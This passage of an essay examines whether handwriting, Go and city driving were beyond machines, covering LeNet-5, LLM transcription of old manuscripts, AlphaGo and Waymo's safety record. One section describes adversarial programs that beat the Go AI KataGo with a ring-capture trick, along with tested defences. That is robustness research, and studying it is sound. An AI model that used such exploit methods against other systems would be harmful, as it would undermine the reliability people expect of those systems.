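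Their program, LeNet-5, is a convolutional network, which means that it slides small filters across a picture. It has about 60,000 adjustable values, called weights. To train it, LeCun and colleagues used 60,000 labelled digits, handwritten by Census Bureau employees and high-school students. Training goes like this:

1. The picture of a digit enters the network as a grid of 32 by 32 numbers, one for the darkness of each dot.
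2. A filter covers a patch of 5 by 5 dots, multiplies each dot by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means that the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, for example the end of a stroke. The same filter passes over the whole picture, and its totals form a map of where the pattern occurs. There are six such filters at this stage.
3. The network averages each map over blocks of 2 by 2, so that only rough positions survive. This helps, because no two people put the corner of a seven in quite the same place.
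4. Further filters look for combinations of patterns in these maps. A stroke end at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and another stroke end near the bottom suggest a seven.
5. The last layers turn all this into ten scores, one for each digit. The digit with the best score is the answer.
6. The training procedure compares the scores with the label and corrects the weights slightly, as in the example of the faces, working backwards from the scores to the first filters. Then it takes the next picture.

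LeCun and colleagues trained the network on the whole training set twenty times. Its error rate on 10,000 new digits settled at 0.95 percent after about ten passes. When they added 540,000 artificially distorted copies to the training set, the error rate fell to 0.8 percent. Some of the digits the network still got wrong are ambiguous. People can easily read several of the others, but the training set had few examples in those styles.

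The network learned from examples what the end of a stroke looks like, but its designers also built in some knowledge. They knew that a seven is still a seven if it moves a little to the left, so they chose small filters that work the same way everywhere in the image.

### How many checks still went to a person?

To read a check, a program has to find the amount and cut it into characters, which may touch, as well as recognise the digits. The program from LeCun's group tried many cuts, used the network to score the pieces, threw out any string that could not be a sum of money, and kept the best-scoring string that remained. If its confidence in the result was too low, it passed the check to a person. Banks considered such a machine worth having if it read half of all checks correctly and got no more than about 1 percent wrong.

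Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, tested their system on a natural mixture of business checks, which are mostly printed, and personal checks, which are mostly handwritten. It read 50 percent correctly, misread 1 percent and rejected 49 percent, which would go to a person. About one in fifty of the checks it did not reject was therefore wrong. The equipment maker NCR built the system into its machines, and a bank began using it in June 1996, seven years before the economists' paper. The 1998 paper also reports better results, with 82 percent correct and 17 percent rejected, but those are for printed business checks and don't show how well the system read handwriting.

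A machine could therefore succeed commercially while leaving nearly half the work undone, and the least legible handwriting was presumably in that half. The check figures alone are not enough to establish that machines could read whatever most adults can. The Postal Service's 98 percent is much closer to being enough. Susskind also lists reading the handwriting on checks as a task that machines have taken over, but he cites a phone app that reads handwritten equations, and the post office would have been a better example.

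The 2003 sentence was right only about the method. Nobody has produced a set of rules for reading messy handwriting, but machines learned to read it without one. The wider premise, that a computer needs explicit rules for the task, had already proved false when the paper came out.

### Old manuscripts

Old letters are a harder test than checks or envelopes because they can contain anything, not just a sum of money or an address. Humphries (2025), in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, reports that he and Lianne Leddy gave Google's general-purpose model Gemini 3 Pro 50 English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, totalling about 10,000 words. The model got 1.67 percent of the characters and 4.42 percent of the words wrong. Excluding errors in punctuation and capitals, which are often ambiguous in old documents, the rates were 0.69 and 1.33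 percent. Transkribus, the best-known specialised system, gets about 8 percent of characters wrong unless users first train it on samples. Eighteen months earlier, an older Gemini model misread about one word in five.

Humphries considers the problem solved for English and puts the model at the level of a professional typist. He cites a study in which experienced typists got 0.95 percent of characters wrong and novices 3.2 percent. But those typists were copying typed pages, so the study mainly measured their typing, and Humphries reports no test of human readers on his own 50 documents. Even so, the model probably reads these pages better than most adults would, and the 2003 paper used most adults as its standard.

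In a follow-up, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (2026), Humphries had two other models transcribe the same pages. A person then checked only the places where either of them disagreed with Gemini, about 4 percent of the text. This caught 106 of the 139 remaining errors in wording. All three models had made the same mistake in the other 33. About a third of these were modernised spellings, such as "Moose" where the writer had put "Mooss". Another third were page numbers and words on damaged paper, and a few were dates and figures, which a reader can't guess from the context. People still take the doubtful cases, much as they did at the bank, but their share has dropped from about half to 4 percent.

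Results are much worse for some other kinds of writing:

- *Medieval English court rolls.* *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports 3.8 percent of characters and 11.9 percent of words wrong, for a specially trained network whose output Gemini 3 Pro then corrected.
- *Medieval Arabic scientific manuscripts.* In *ATHAAR* (2026) the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got between 16.3 and 21.7 percent of characters wrong. Its error rate for words was three to four times as high, because a single misread dot spoils an Arabic word.
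- *Many languages and scripts together.* On the handwritten pages of the *METATR* (2026) benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro got 28.5 percent of characters wrong, Claude Opus 4.5 31.2 percent and GPT-5.1 59.5 percent.

Handwriting can't be the only difficulty in the Arabic benchmark, since Claude did even worse on its printed pages, with an error rate of 53.5 percent. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) notes that old manuscripts also have abbreviations, irregular gaps between words, damage, and few transcribed examples of any one hand. The study examined how many errors scholars of Greek papyri can tolerate, and found that one of their tasks still works with 20 percent of characters wrong, while another needs no more than 3 percent. The Arabic error rates may therefore be tolerable for some purposes and too high for others.

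The claim about checks still fails despite these results, because few adults can read a medieval Arabic treatise. The results would not count against a claim that machines cannot match the specialists who can, but that claim would be risky to make now, given how fast the English results improved.

### Whose rules does the machine follow?

Autor and Susskind agree that machines now do many tasks that the theory called nonroutine, but they disagree about why. Autor thinks learning systems recover the unspoken rules people follow, which would mean that reading a check was always a routine task whose rules nobody had stated. Susskind thinks machines follow rules of their own. If he is right, the distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer shows what machines can do.

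Handwriting gives some support to Autor's side. A mark is a seven only because people take it for one, so a network learning to read must learn to agree with human judgements. In Go, by contrast, a player can learn from the result of the game without any human opinion. LeNet's small filters also have a precedent in biology, since neurons in a cat's visual system respond similarly to small patches of the visual field.

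But a machine can give the same answers as people without following the same steps. LeCun and colleagues tried many methods on the same collection of digits. One stored all 60,000 training pictures and looked for the closest match, pixel by pixel, and was wrong 5 percent of the time. A version that allowed for small shifts and distortions was wrong 1.1 percent of the time. The best version of another technique, which draws mathematical boundaries between the digits, was wrong 0.8 percent of the time, the same as LeNet-5. These methods read digits about equally well but work so differently that they can't all have recovered the rule in a human reader's head, which favours Susskind.

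The mistakes are less conclusive evidence of how machines read. LeNet misread some digits that people find easy, which suggests that it was not reading as people do. Humphries found that 61 percent of Gemini's errors replaced what was on the page with something more probable. He contrasts this with human typists, who make 68 percent of their errors through slips such as hitting the wrong key. But typing slips are not evidence of how people read. Human readers also overlook misspellings because they see the word they expect, so the model may be like them in this respect.

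Susskind adds that the latest machines are opaque. Since nobody can check whether their rules resemble human ones, he prefers the broader explanation. That explanation is safer, but opacity makes it just as hard to show that the rules differ. Autor and colleagues had already made part of his point in the 2003 paper, when they called it a fallacy to assume that a computer must reproduce everything a person does. Their example was the cash machine, which replaced much of a bank teller's work though it could not verify a signature.

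Susskind's replacement for the old theory is less convincing. He would ask whether a task is "routinisable", meaning whether someone could feasibly articulate rules for a machine to do it, even if people do it another way. But nobody articulated the rules that LeNet ended up with. And without a way to tell beforehand which tasks are routinisable, people end up applying the word after a machine has succeeded, as they did with "routine" at Cabot Bank.

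### Are there any rules to find?

Autor and Susskind both assume that a skilled reader follows some set of rules. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, doubts that such skills come down to rules at all. Cheng thinks the difficulty is that the conditions all depend on one another, whereas the usual view is that experts can't state their rules because there are too many conditions to list. The example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. The right angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he pushed, which depended on the angle of his wrist a moment before. A list of if-then rules has to split this into separate cases. Handwriting seems to be similar. Whether a short stroke is the bar of a seven or a slip of the pen depends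 on its length, the slant of the other strokes and how the same person writes the rest of the line.

Cheng also gives a formal argument that no set of human-readable rules could describe everything a large language model does. Such rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing experts, and expert systems are much weaker than language models.

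The argument has a gap, because history shows only that the expert systems people built were weaker. A far longer list of rules, which no interview could produce, might do better. Cheng's claim that such knowledge is impossible to write down is also too strong, since LeNet-5 is written down as some 60,000 numbers and the arithmetic to apply to them. Nobody has a version short enough for a person to read and use. After decades of trying to build recognisers by hand, it is reasonable to conclude that there may be no compact rules for reading handwriting, though this is not proved.

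Even this weaker claim is a problem for Autor's explanation, because training can't uncover a neat set of human rules if there isn't one. But it doesn't support the no-rules argument, because Cheng is describing a limit on what people can explain, and thinks robots are already learning skills like Cook Ding's through imitation and trial and error.

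## Did Go need human intuition?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but for almost twenty years after a computer beat the world chess champion, Go was the standard example of a game that needs human intuition.

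Before that, chess was the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Dreyfus had also expected good chess to require a different kind of machine. Deep Blue could only play chess when it beat Kasparov in May 1997, so Hofstadter's guess was wrong. Two months later, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) presented Go as the better test and predicted that a computer's victory over a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing.

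### Too many moves, and no way to score them

Deep Blue used a formula to score the positions its search reached. Such formulas start by adding up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The program then adjusts for where the pieces stand and how safe the king is.

Both the search and the scoring seemed unworkable in Go. On average, a chess player has about 35 legal moves and a Go player about 200. Over four moves, that makes 1.5 million possibilities in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. The New York Times calculated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to choose a single Go move by looking fourteen moves ahead, even if it skipped nearly all the possibilities.

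The search would also have been of little use because nobody knew how to score the positions at the end of it. Go has no king, and all the stones are alike. Counting territory mid-game is misleading, since one more stone may turn a player's large enclosure into a captured group. Experienced players look at a group and sense whether it is "alive", meaning that the opponent can't capture it, but programmers found this sense very hard to turn into an algorithm.

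The article gives both difficulties as reasons why Go needs intuition, but the number of moves can't have been the main obstacle. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the program AlphaGo, gives typical figures of 35 possible moves a turn for 80 turns in chess, and 250 moves a turn for 150 turns in Go. These figures imply a number of possible games with 124 digits for chess and 360 for Go, and no computer could search through either. Chess programs coped because they could stop searching after a few moves and still score the position fairly reliably, which Go programs could not do.

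"Nobody can score a Go position" might mean that no person could write down a formula for the score, which was true in 1997 and is the premise of the no-rules argument. It might also mean that no calculation could ever match an expert's judgment, which is the intuition argument. The poor results of hand-written programs were evidence only for the first claim.

David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs of the time, told the newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go". His own program held about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group, and considered only five or ten moves each turn. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go fan, thought that a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program in a few months, and said that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go".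 Fotland was right about brute force. Hut's estimate, though hedged, was about eighty years too long, because the weakness of the programs in 1997 was poor evidence of how fast they would improve.

Programmers found a partial way round the scoring problem in the 2000s. To score a position, a program played many quick games from it to the end, choosing moves more or less at random, and counted how often each side won. The method was crude, but nobody had to explain what made a position good. Programs of this type reached strong amateur level. One of them, Crazy Stone, beat the former Japanese champion Yoshio Ishida in 2013 with a head start of extra stones, according to Wei's *Notch one more for computers*. In 2014, a *Wired* article excerpted in Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* called expert-level Go one of AI's greatest unsolved riddles. According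 to Silver and colleagues, people thought a win over a professional on equal terms was at least a decade away. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves, another to judge positions, and a search to combine them. Both networks received the board as an image, much as LeNet received images of digits.

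The policy network proposes moves by giving every legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an internet Go server, raising the probability of the move that the human expert played. On positions it had not seen, it picked the expert's move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier program. A copy of the network then played against older versions of itself, and after each game training made the moves that led to a win more probable and those that led to a loss less so. Without looking ahead, this improved copy won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

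The value network judges positions by estimating who will win. When DeepMind trained it on whole human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share one outcome. DeepMind therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself, and trained the value network on one position from each. The value network's estimates were then almost as accurate as those from playing out many games with the policy network, with one 15,000th of the computation.

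The search consists of many simulations. Each one runs as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position that is new to the search.
2. The policy network gives each legal move in that position a probability.
3. The program scores the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end.
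4. It adds this score to the running average of every move on the path it followed.

When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move that the simulations have tried most often. "Most promising" has an exact meaning here. In each position, the program follows the move for which this sum is highest:

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average score so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability the policy network gives the move. N is the number of times the simulations have tried the move, and T is the total for all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Everything after Q is a bonus for moves with a high P that the search has seldom tried. The bonus shrinks as N grows, so the average score gradually counts for more than the policy network's probability.

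Suppose that c is 1, that there are only three possible moves, and that the program has run 100 simulations:

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 71 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.36 | 29 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Human experts would rarely play C, but the search tries it next because it has not tried it yet. If the simulation gives C −0.5, its sum drops to about −0.30 and the search returns to A. If the simulation gives it +0.5, the sum rises to 0.70 and the search keeps returning to C as long as the results stay good.

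AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Silver and colleagues suggest this is perhaps closer to how people play. AlphaGo's networks use arithmetic to supply roughly what players mean by intuition, a quick sense of which few moves deserve attention and who is ahead. Nobody had to state the rules for making these judgments.

### Lee Sedol and AlphaGo Zero

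In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and won four. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that almost all of them said no human would play it, and that DeepMind's engineers put the chance that one would at 1 in 10,000. Lee thought for more than twelve minutes before answering, and lost the game. He said afterwards that he had thought AlphaGo was based on probability calculation, but that this move had changed his mind and the program was surely creative. One of the engineers called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program", and Dean, who teaches the methods behind it at Cornell, basically agrees.

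Lee and the engineer may both be right. A move like the 37th starts with a tiny P, like move C in the table, and AlphaGo plays it only if it keeps scoring well in the simulations. So AlphaGo can't have found it by copying what experts usually do.

The intuition argument failed for Go because it held that a machine could not match the expert, and AlphaGo did. The newspaper was also wrong about what such a victory would mean, because AlphaGo could only play Go.

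A defender of intuition could still argue that AlphaGo's intuition came from the human games in its training, and there was some evidence for this. Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better with the network trained to imitate people than with an improved copy of it, even though the copy was the stronger player. They suggested that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves.

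AlphaGo Zero provided evidence against that reply the following year. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes how the program started with only the rules and learned entirely by playing itself. Its search found better moves than its network did alone, so the network learned from the search, and the improved network then strengthened the next search. After three days of training, it beat the original AlphaGo 100–0 (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017).

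AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any master without learning anything from the masters. But Go is unusually suited to this kind of learning, because a program can simulate the game perfectly, every game ends in a clear win or loss, and practice takes only computing time. Few other skills that people call tacit have all three advantages, so AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence about how soon machines will acquire those skills.

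### How to beat a superhuman program

KataGo is a free program that, like AlphaGo Zero, learned largely by playing itself, and it is far stronger than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

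The earliest attacker exploited a technicality by getting KataGo, running without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. After the researchers blocked this, a new attacker found a way to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. KataGo still lost 72 percent of games when it ran ten million simulations a move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

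The attacker loses to ordinary amateurs, but people can learn its trick. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anybody. Other players have since used the trick to beat several other leading programs.

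### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of its games with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

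- *More ring positions in training.* KataGo's developers kept adding them, but the version of May 2024 lost 56 percent of its games to a newly trained attacker, even with 65,536 simulations a move. Another attacker beat a slightly older version with an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.
- *An arms race.* The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers but lost 42 percent of its games to the last one, with the same amount of search.
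- *A different kind of network.* KataGo's network slides small filters over the board, as LeNet's does over a digit. Its developer suspected that it had learned a local way of telling whether a group is alive, which breaks down for large groups. The researchers therefore built a program around a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78 percent of its games to a ring attack.

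The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 percent of its games against the defender from the arms race when the defender ran 512 simulations a move, but only 4 percent when it ran 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely cause of the weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to deal with such rings. Their figures cover networks up to May 2024, and later ones may do better.

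KataGo is still well ahead of people in normal play. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one in July 2026, but he began each game with two extra stones and had five hours, while KataGo had only 20 seconds a move. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the handicap. A Hong Kong report of the deciding game, 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), put his chance of winning at the start at 99 percent. Even with the handicap, he lost the first game badly.

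Shin seems to have beaten KataGo without the ring trick. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese report of his first win, describes an opening that settled much of the board, after which he carefully protected his lead. So the best player alive needed two extra stones to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, while an expert using the ring trick could once give it nine stones and still win.

### Does the ring rescue intuition?

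The ring attack gives defenders of intuition a valid argument. Anyone who understands why a surrounded group dies can apply that understanding to a group of any shape, and Tseng and colleagues say that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against the attack. KataGo trained on many examples of the attack and still lost to new variants. What it had learned about life and death worked for the shapes that normally come up but was less general than what an amateur knows.

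This weakness does not make the intuition argument right. The 1997 forecasts were about normal games against champions, and machines have won those. The weakness also does not seem to come from calculation itself. The attackers are calculating programs too, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used the trick before, although enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo for years. Training on any one fixed attack also takes little compute and is an effective defence against it.

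The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair to the machine, because the attacker could practise for as long as it needed against an opponent that never changed. Nobody has tested a human player that way. Go masters may have blind spots too. Before the 37th move, they agreed on which moves were not worth considering, and they were wrong about at least one of them.

People have one clear advantage, the ability to learn from a single loss, but that isn't intuition. A professional who lost a huge ring of stones would watch out for rings in the next game, whereas a frozen copy of KataGo can keep losing the same way until somebody retrains it.

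The attacks fit the unusual-cases argument much better, because they show that a machine can be far better than any human in ordinary positions and still fail in strange ones that a beginner could handle. This matters little in Go, where such positions hardly ever arise unless an opponent sets them up, but it matters more in traffic, where strange situations arise on their own.

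## Was driving in traffic beyond machines?

The economists who called deciphering a scrawled check a nonroutine task also put driving through city traffic in that category. A year later two of them, Levy and Murnane (2004), wrote in *The New Division of Labor* that a truck's left turn across oncoming traffic was especially hard to program. Driverless cars now make that turn every day in several American cities. But they arrived years later than their builders had promised, and in November 2026 California banned the leading company's driverless cars from freeways, partly because they kept driving into roadworks.

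### The bakery truck

In the example, a bakery delivery driver makes a turn. He faces oncoming cars, traffic lights, storefronts, billboards, trees and a traffic policeman, and has to judge where each of them is and whether it is a hazard. A programmer could start by capturing what the driver sees with a video camera. But so many factors matter that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce his behaviour, according to a sentence Susskind quotes.

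The left turn was a good example to choose. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* quotes Nathaniel Fairfield, an engineer at Waymo, which grew out of Google's car project. He calls such turns "one of the trickiest things you can do in driving". The driver has to find a gap, and in dense traffic may have to edge forward and negotiate with other drivers without words.

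This is the no-rules argument again, but Levy and Murnane worded it carefully. In a longer extract quoted in the blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, they call putting the driver's knowledge into software "at present enormously difficult" except in highly structured situations. They also wrote in their opening chapter that the boundary between human and computer work shifts as computer science advances. The blog post still treats the passage as a claim that driving is beyond computers, as many readers probably did, and says that Google's car refuted it.

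### From the desert to city streets

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered a million dollars for the fastest vehicle to drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished, and the best one got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a similar 132-mile course. Stanley, a Volkswagen from Stanford University, won.

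Stanley learned to recognize drivable ground from examples, so its builders did not have to write down what it looks like. A person drove the car over rough ground, and the software labeled whatever had passed under the wheels as drivable. During the race, the program classified nearby ground from laser measurements and used the results to learn to recognize drivable ground further ahead in the camera image.

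Susskind points to Stanley, a driverless car of 2005, as a sign of how quickly machines overtook the economists' predictions, though he adds in a footnote that such early cars had a low level of autonomy. Stanley also had no oncoming traffic to turn across. DARPA's 2007 race was closer to the economists' example. The course, on a disused air base in California, had no pedestrians or traffic lights, but vehicles had to obey traffic law, merge and cross junctions among other robots and some cars with human drivers. Six of the eleven starters finished, and Boss, from Carnegie Mellon University, won.

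Google then hired leading members of both winning teams. *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles* quotes a New Yorker account of their early targets. They first had to cover 100,000 miles on public roads, which took them less than a year. Google's founders also laid out ten 100-mile routes around the San Francisco Bay, and a run counted only if the person at the wheel never steered or touched the brakes. The team completed all ten in a year and a half. In 2020, Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix.

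In outline, such a car turns left like this:

1. It measures its surroundings with lasers, radar and cameras, and works out its position by comparing the measurements with a detailed map.
2. Neural networks trained on labelled examples pick out the cars, cyclists and pedestrians.
3. Other trained software predicts several paths that each of them might take over the next few seconds.
4. The car compares possible moves of its own, such as waiting, edging forward or going, and rejects those that come too close to any likely path.
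5. It repeats all this many times a second, so it can still stop if an oncoming car speeds up.

Engineers wrote some of the rules, such as stopping at a red light, but nobody wrote down how to tell a cyclist from a signpost or how to guess whether an oncoming driver will slow down. The argument that machines can't do what people can't write rules for failed for driving, as it had for handwriting. Levy and Murnane's own sentence made a narrower claim, and it was right only that written rules would not be enough.

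### A train on invisible tracks

Autor was less impressed by Google's car. In 2014 he wrote that engineers have two ways to automate a task whose rules nobody knows. They can let the machine learn from examples or simplify its surroundings so that it needs less flexibility, which he called environmental control. Ordinary cars already depend on environmental control, because they barely work off smooth surfaces and people have paved a large area of land for them.

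Autor also counted Google's car as a case of environmental control, comparing it to "a train running on invisible tracks". The car found its way mainly by comparing its laser readings with maps on which people had marked every road, signal and sign. It could brake or steer to avoid obstacles, but if the road differed from the map, because of a detour or a police officer directing traffic, it signaled its human operator to take over.

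The comparison fairly describes where the car could go. The car could not drive on an unfamiliar road, which any competent driver can do, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts still point out that Waymo's cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The comparison is much weaker as a reply about the left turn. A map can show the junction, the lights, the storefronts and the trees, but not the oncoming cars, which make the turn dangerous. Google's maps removed only the easier part of the bakery driver's problem, so the car still had to handle the part that Levy and Murnane had thought so hard to program.

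### Why it took so long

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent many years at MIT and has built and sold robots, keeps a chart of 20 forecasts that leading executives had made by 2017 about self-driving cars. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that none of the 18 forecasts due by the end of 2025 had come true. He applies a strict standard, but the industry did miss its dates by a wide margin. American Scientist's *Leave the Driving to It* made a more cautious forecast, with no date, that driverless cars would be far safer if millions of them ever took to the roads.

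The unusual-cases argument explains the delay well. The no-rules argument can't, because Google's cars were already driving through San Francisco by 2010. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd situation, and a car meets each one once in a million miles on average. The car then meets one or another of them about every thousand miles. Suppose also, generously, that engineers permanently fix how their cars handle each kind the first time any of the cars meets it.

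After half a million miles, roughly what Google's cars had driven when the New Yorker wrote about them, the engineers would have seen only 39 percent of the kinds of situation. A car would still meet an unfamiliar kind about every 1,600 miles. After five million miles, fewer than one percent would remain unseen, and a car would meet one only about every 150,000 miles. Real traffic is worse, because the number of kinds isn't fixed and some occur far less than once in a million miles. A car that copes with nearly everything can therefore appear many years before one that is safe without a driver.

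Two accidents illustrate the rare cases. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona, away from any crossing. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing in such places. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a person whom another car had just knocked into its path. General Motors suspended the service soon afterwards and closed it the following year.

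### How many miles are enough?

Deaths are so rare, even with human drivers, that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before its record proves anything about them. The calculation is short. If a car's death rate is r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). Suppose that it has driven n miles without one. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would have given such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, that happens once rn reaches 3, so the distance needed is

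n = 3 / r

About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than eleven years to cover that distance. Less serious harm is more common, so testing for it takes far fewer miles. The table uses the human-driver rates that Waymo publishes for injuries on the streets where it operates, and the national rate for deaths.

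| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | about 0.012 | about 250 million |

Google's ten routes totaled 1,000 miles. By the rule of three, completing them without a touch on the wheel shows only that the car needed help less than once in about 330 miles. Even that estimate is too favorable, because the team could repeat a route until the car succeeded. Sebastian Thrun, who led the project, told the New Yorker that the car could drive itself about 50,000 miles on freeways without a major mistake, and that the risk was still too high. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in the cities where it operates are in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles.

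By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, slightly more than the 250 million needed under the rule of three. But that figure applies only if no one has died, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, someone died when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo was hardly to blame, but human death rates also include deaths for which the surviving driver was not to blame. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 395 million miles, and with two to about 525 million.

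The national death rate is also only a rough benchmark for city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. So nobody can yet say with the usual statistical confidence that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, though the figures for serious injuries make it likely.

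### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's best-known figure is that its cars are in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It calculates the figure in this way:

1. It counts every crash in which its driverless cars were involved and anyone reported an injury, whoever was at fault. Federal rules oblige it to report these crashes. The rate comes to 0.67 per million miles.
2. For human drivers, it takes police records of passenger vehicles in injury crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways, and divides by the miles people drove there.
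3. It raises the human rate to allow for an official estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. The human rate then comes to 3.77 per million miles.
5. The first rate is 82 percent lower than the second. Over the whole distance, that makes 841 fewer crashes.

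Most of these choices are reasonable, and other researchers can repeat the calculation from public data. The third step favors Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about three-quarters. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are also down by 82 percent, with no such correction. Crashes with a serious injury or a death are down by 95 percent, to about three, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had.

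The closest available test of the bakery truck's turn is the number of collisions between vehicles at intersections, though this includes other manoeuvres. Waymo's cars had 15 such crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. The smallest reduction, 48 percent, is in rear-end collisions.

The human drivers in this comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers as well, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. So the 82 percent is a better measure of how much harm the cars prevent than of whether they are more skilled than a good driver paying attention. Part of the gain must come from avoiding drunk and distracted driving, but that probably doesn't explain all of the 96 percent fall at intersections.

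Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raised a different concern in an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). He pointed out that Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles. This limits what the statistics can show. If every new version counted as a new driver, none would ever drive far enough for a comparison of deaths. Waymo pools the versions, and answers that most of its miles are recent and that researchers also pool versions of other safety technology, such as automatic braking.

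### When the traffic lights went out

Crash statistics don't count cars that stop safely but block the road. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stood still at many busy intersections. Unlike Turing's broken traffic light, a dark signal has a rule that drivers must treat it as a four-way stop.

Waymo's cars had that rule too. In a statement that Brooks quotes, the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and later said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively".

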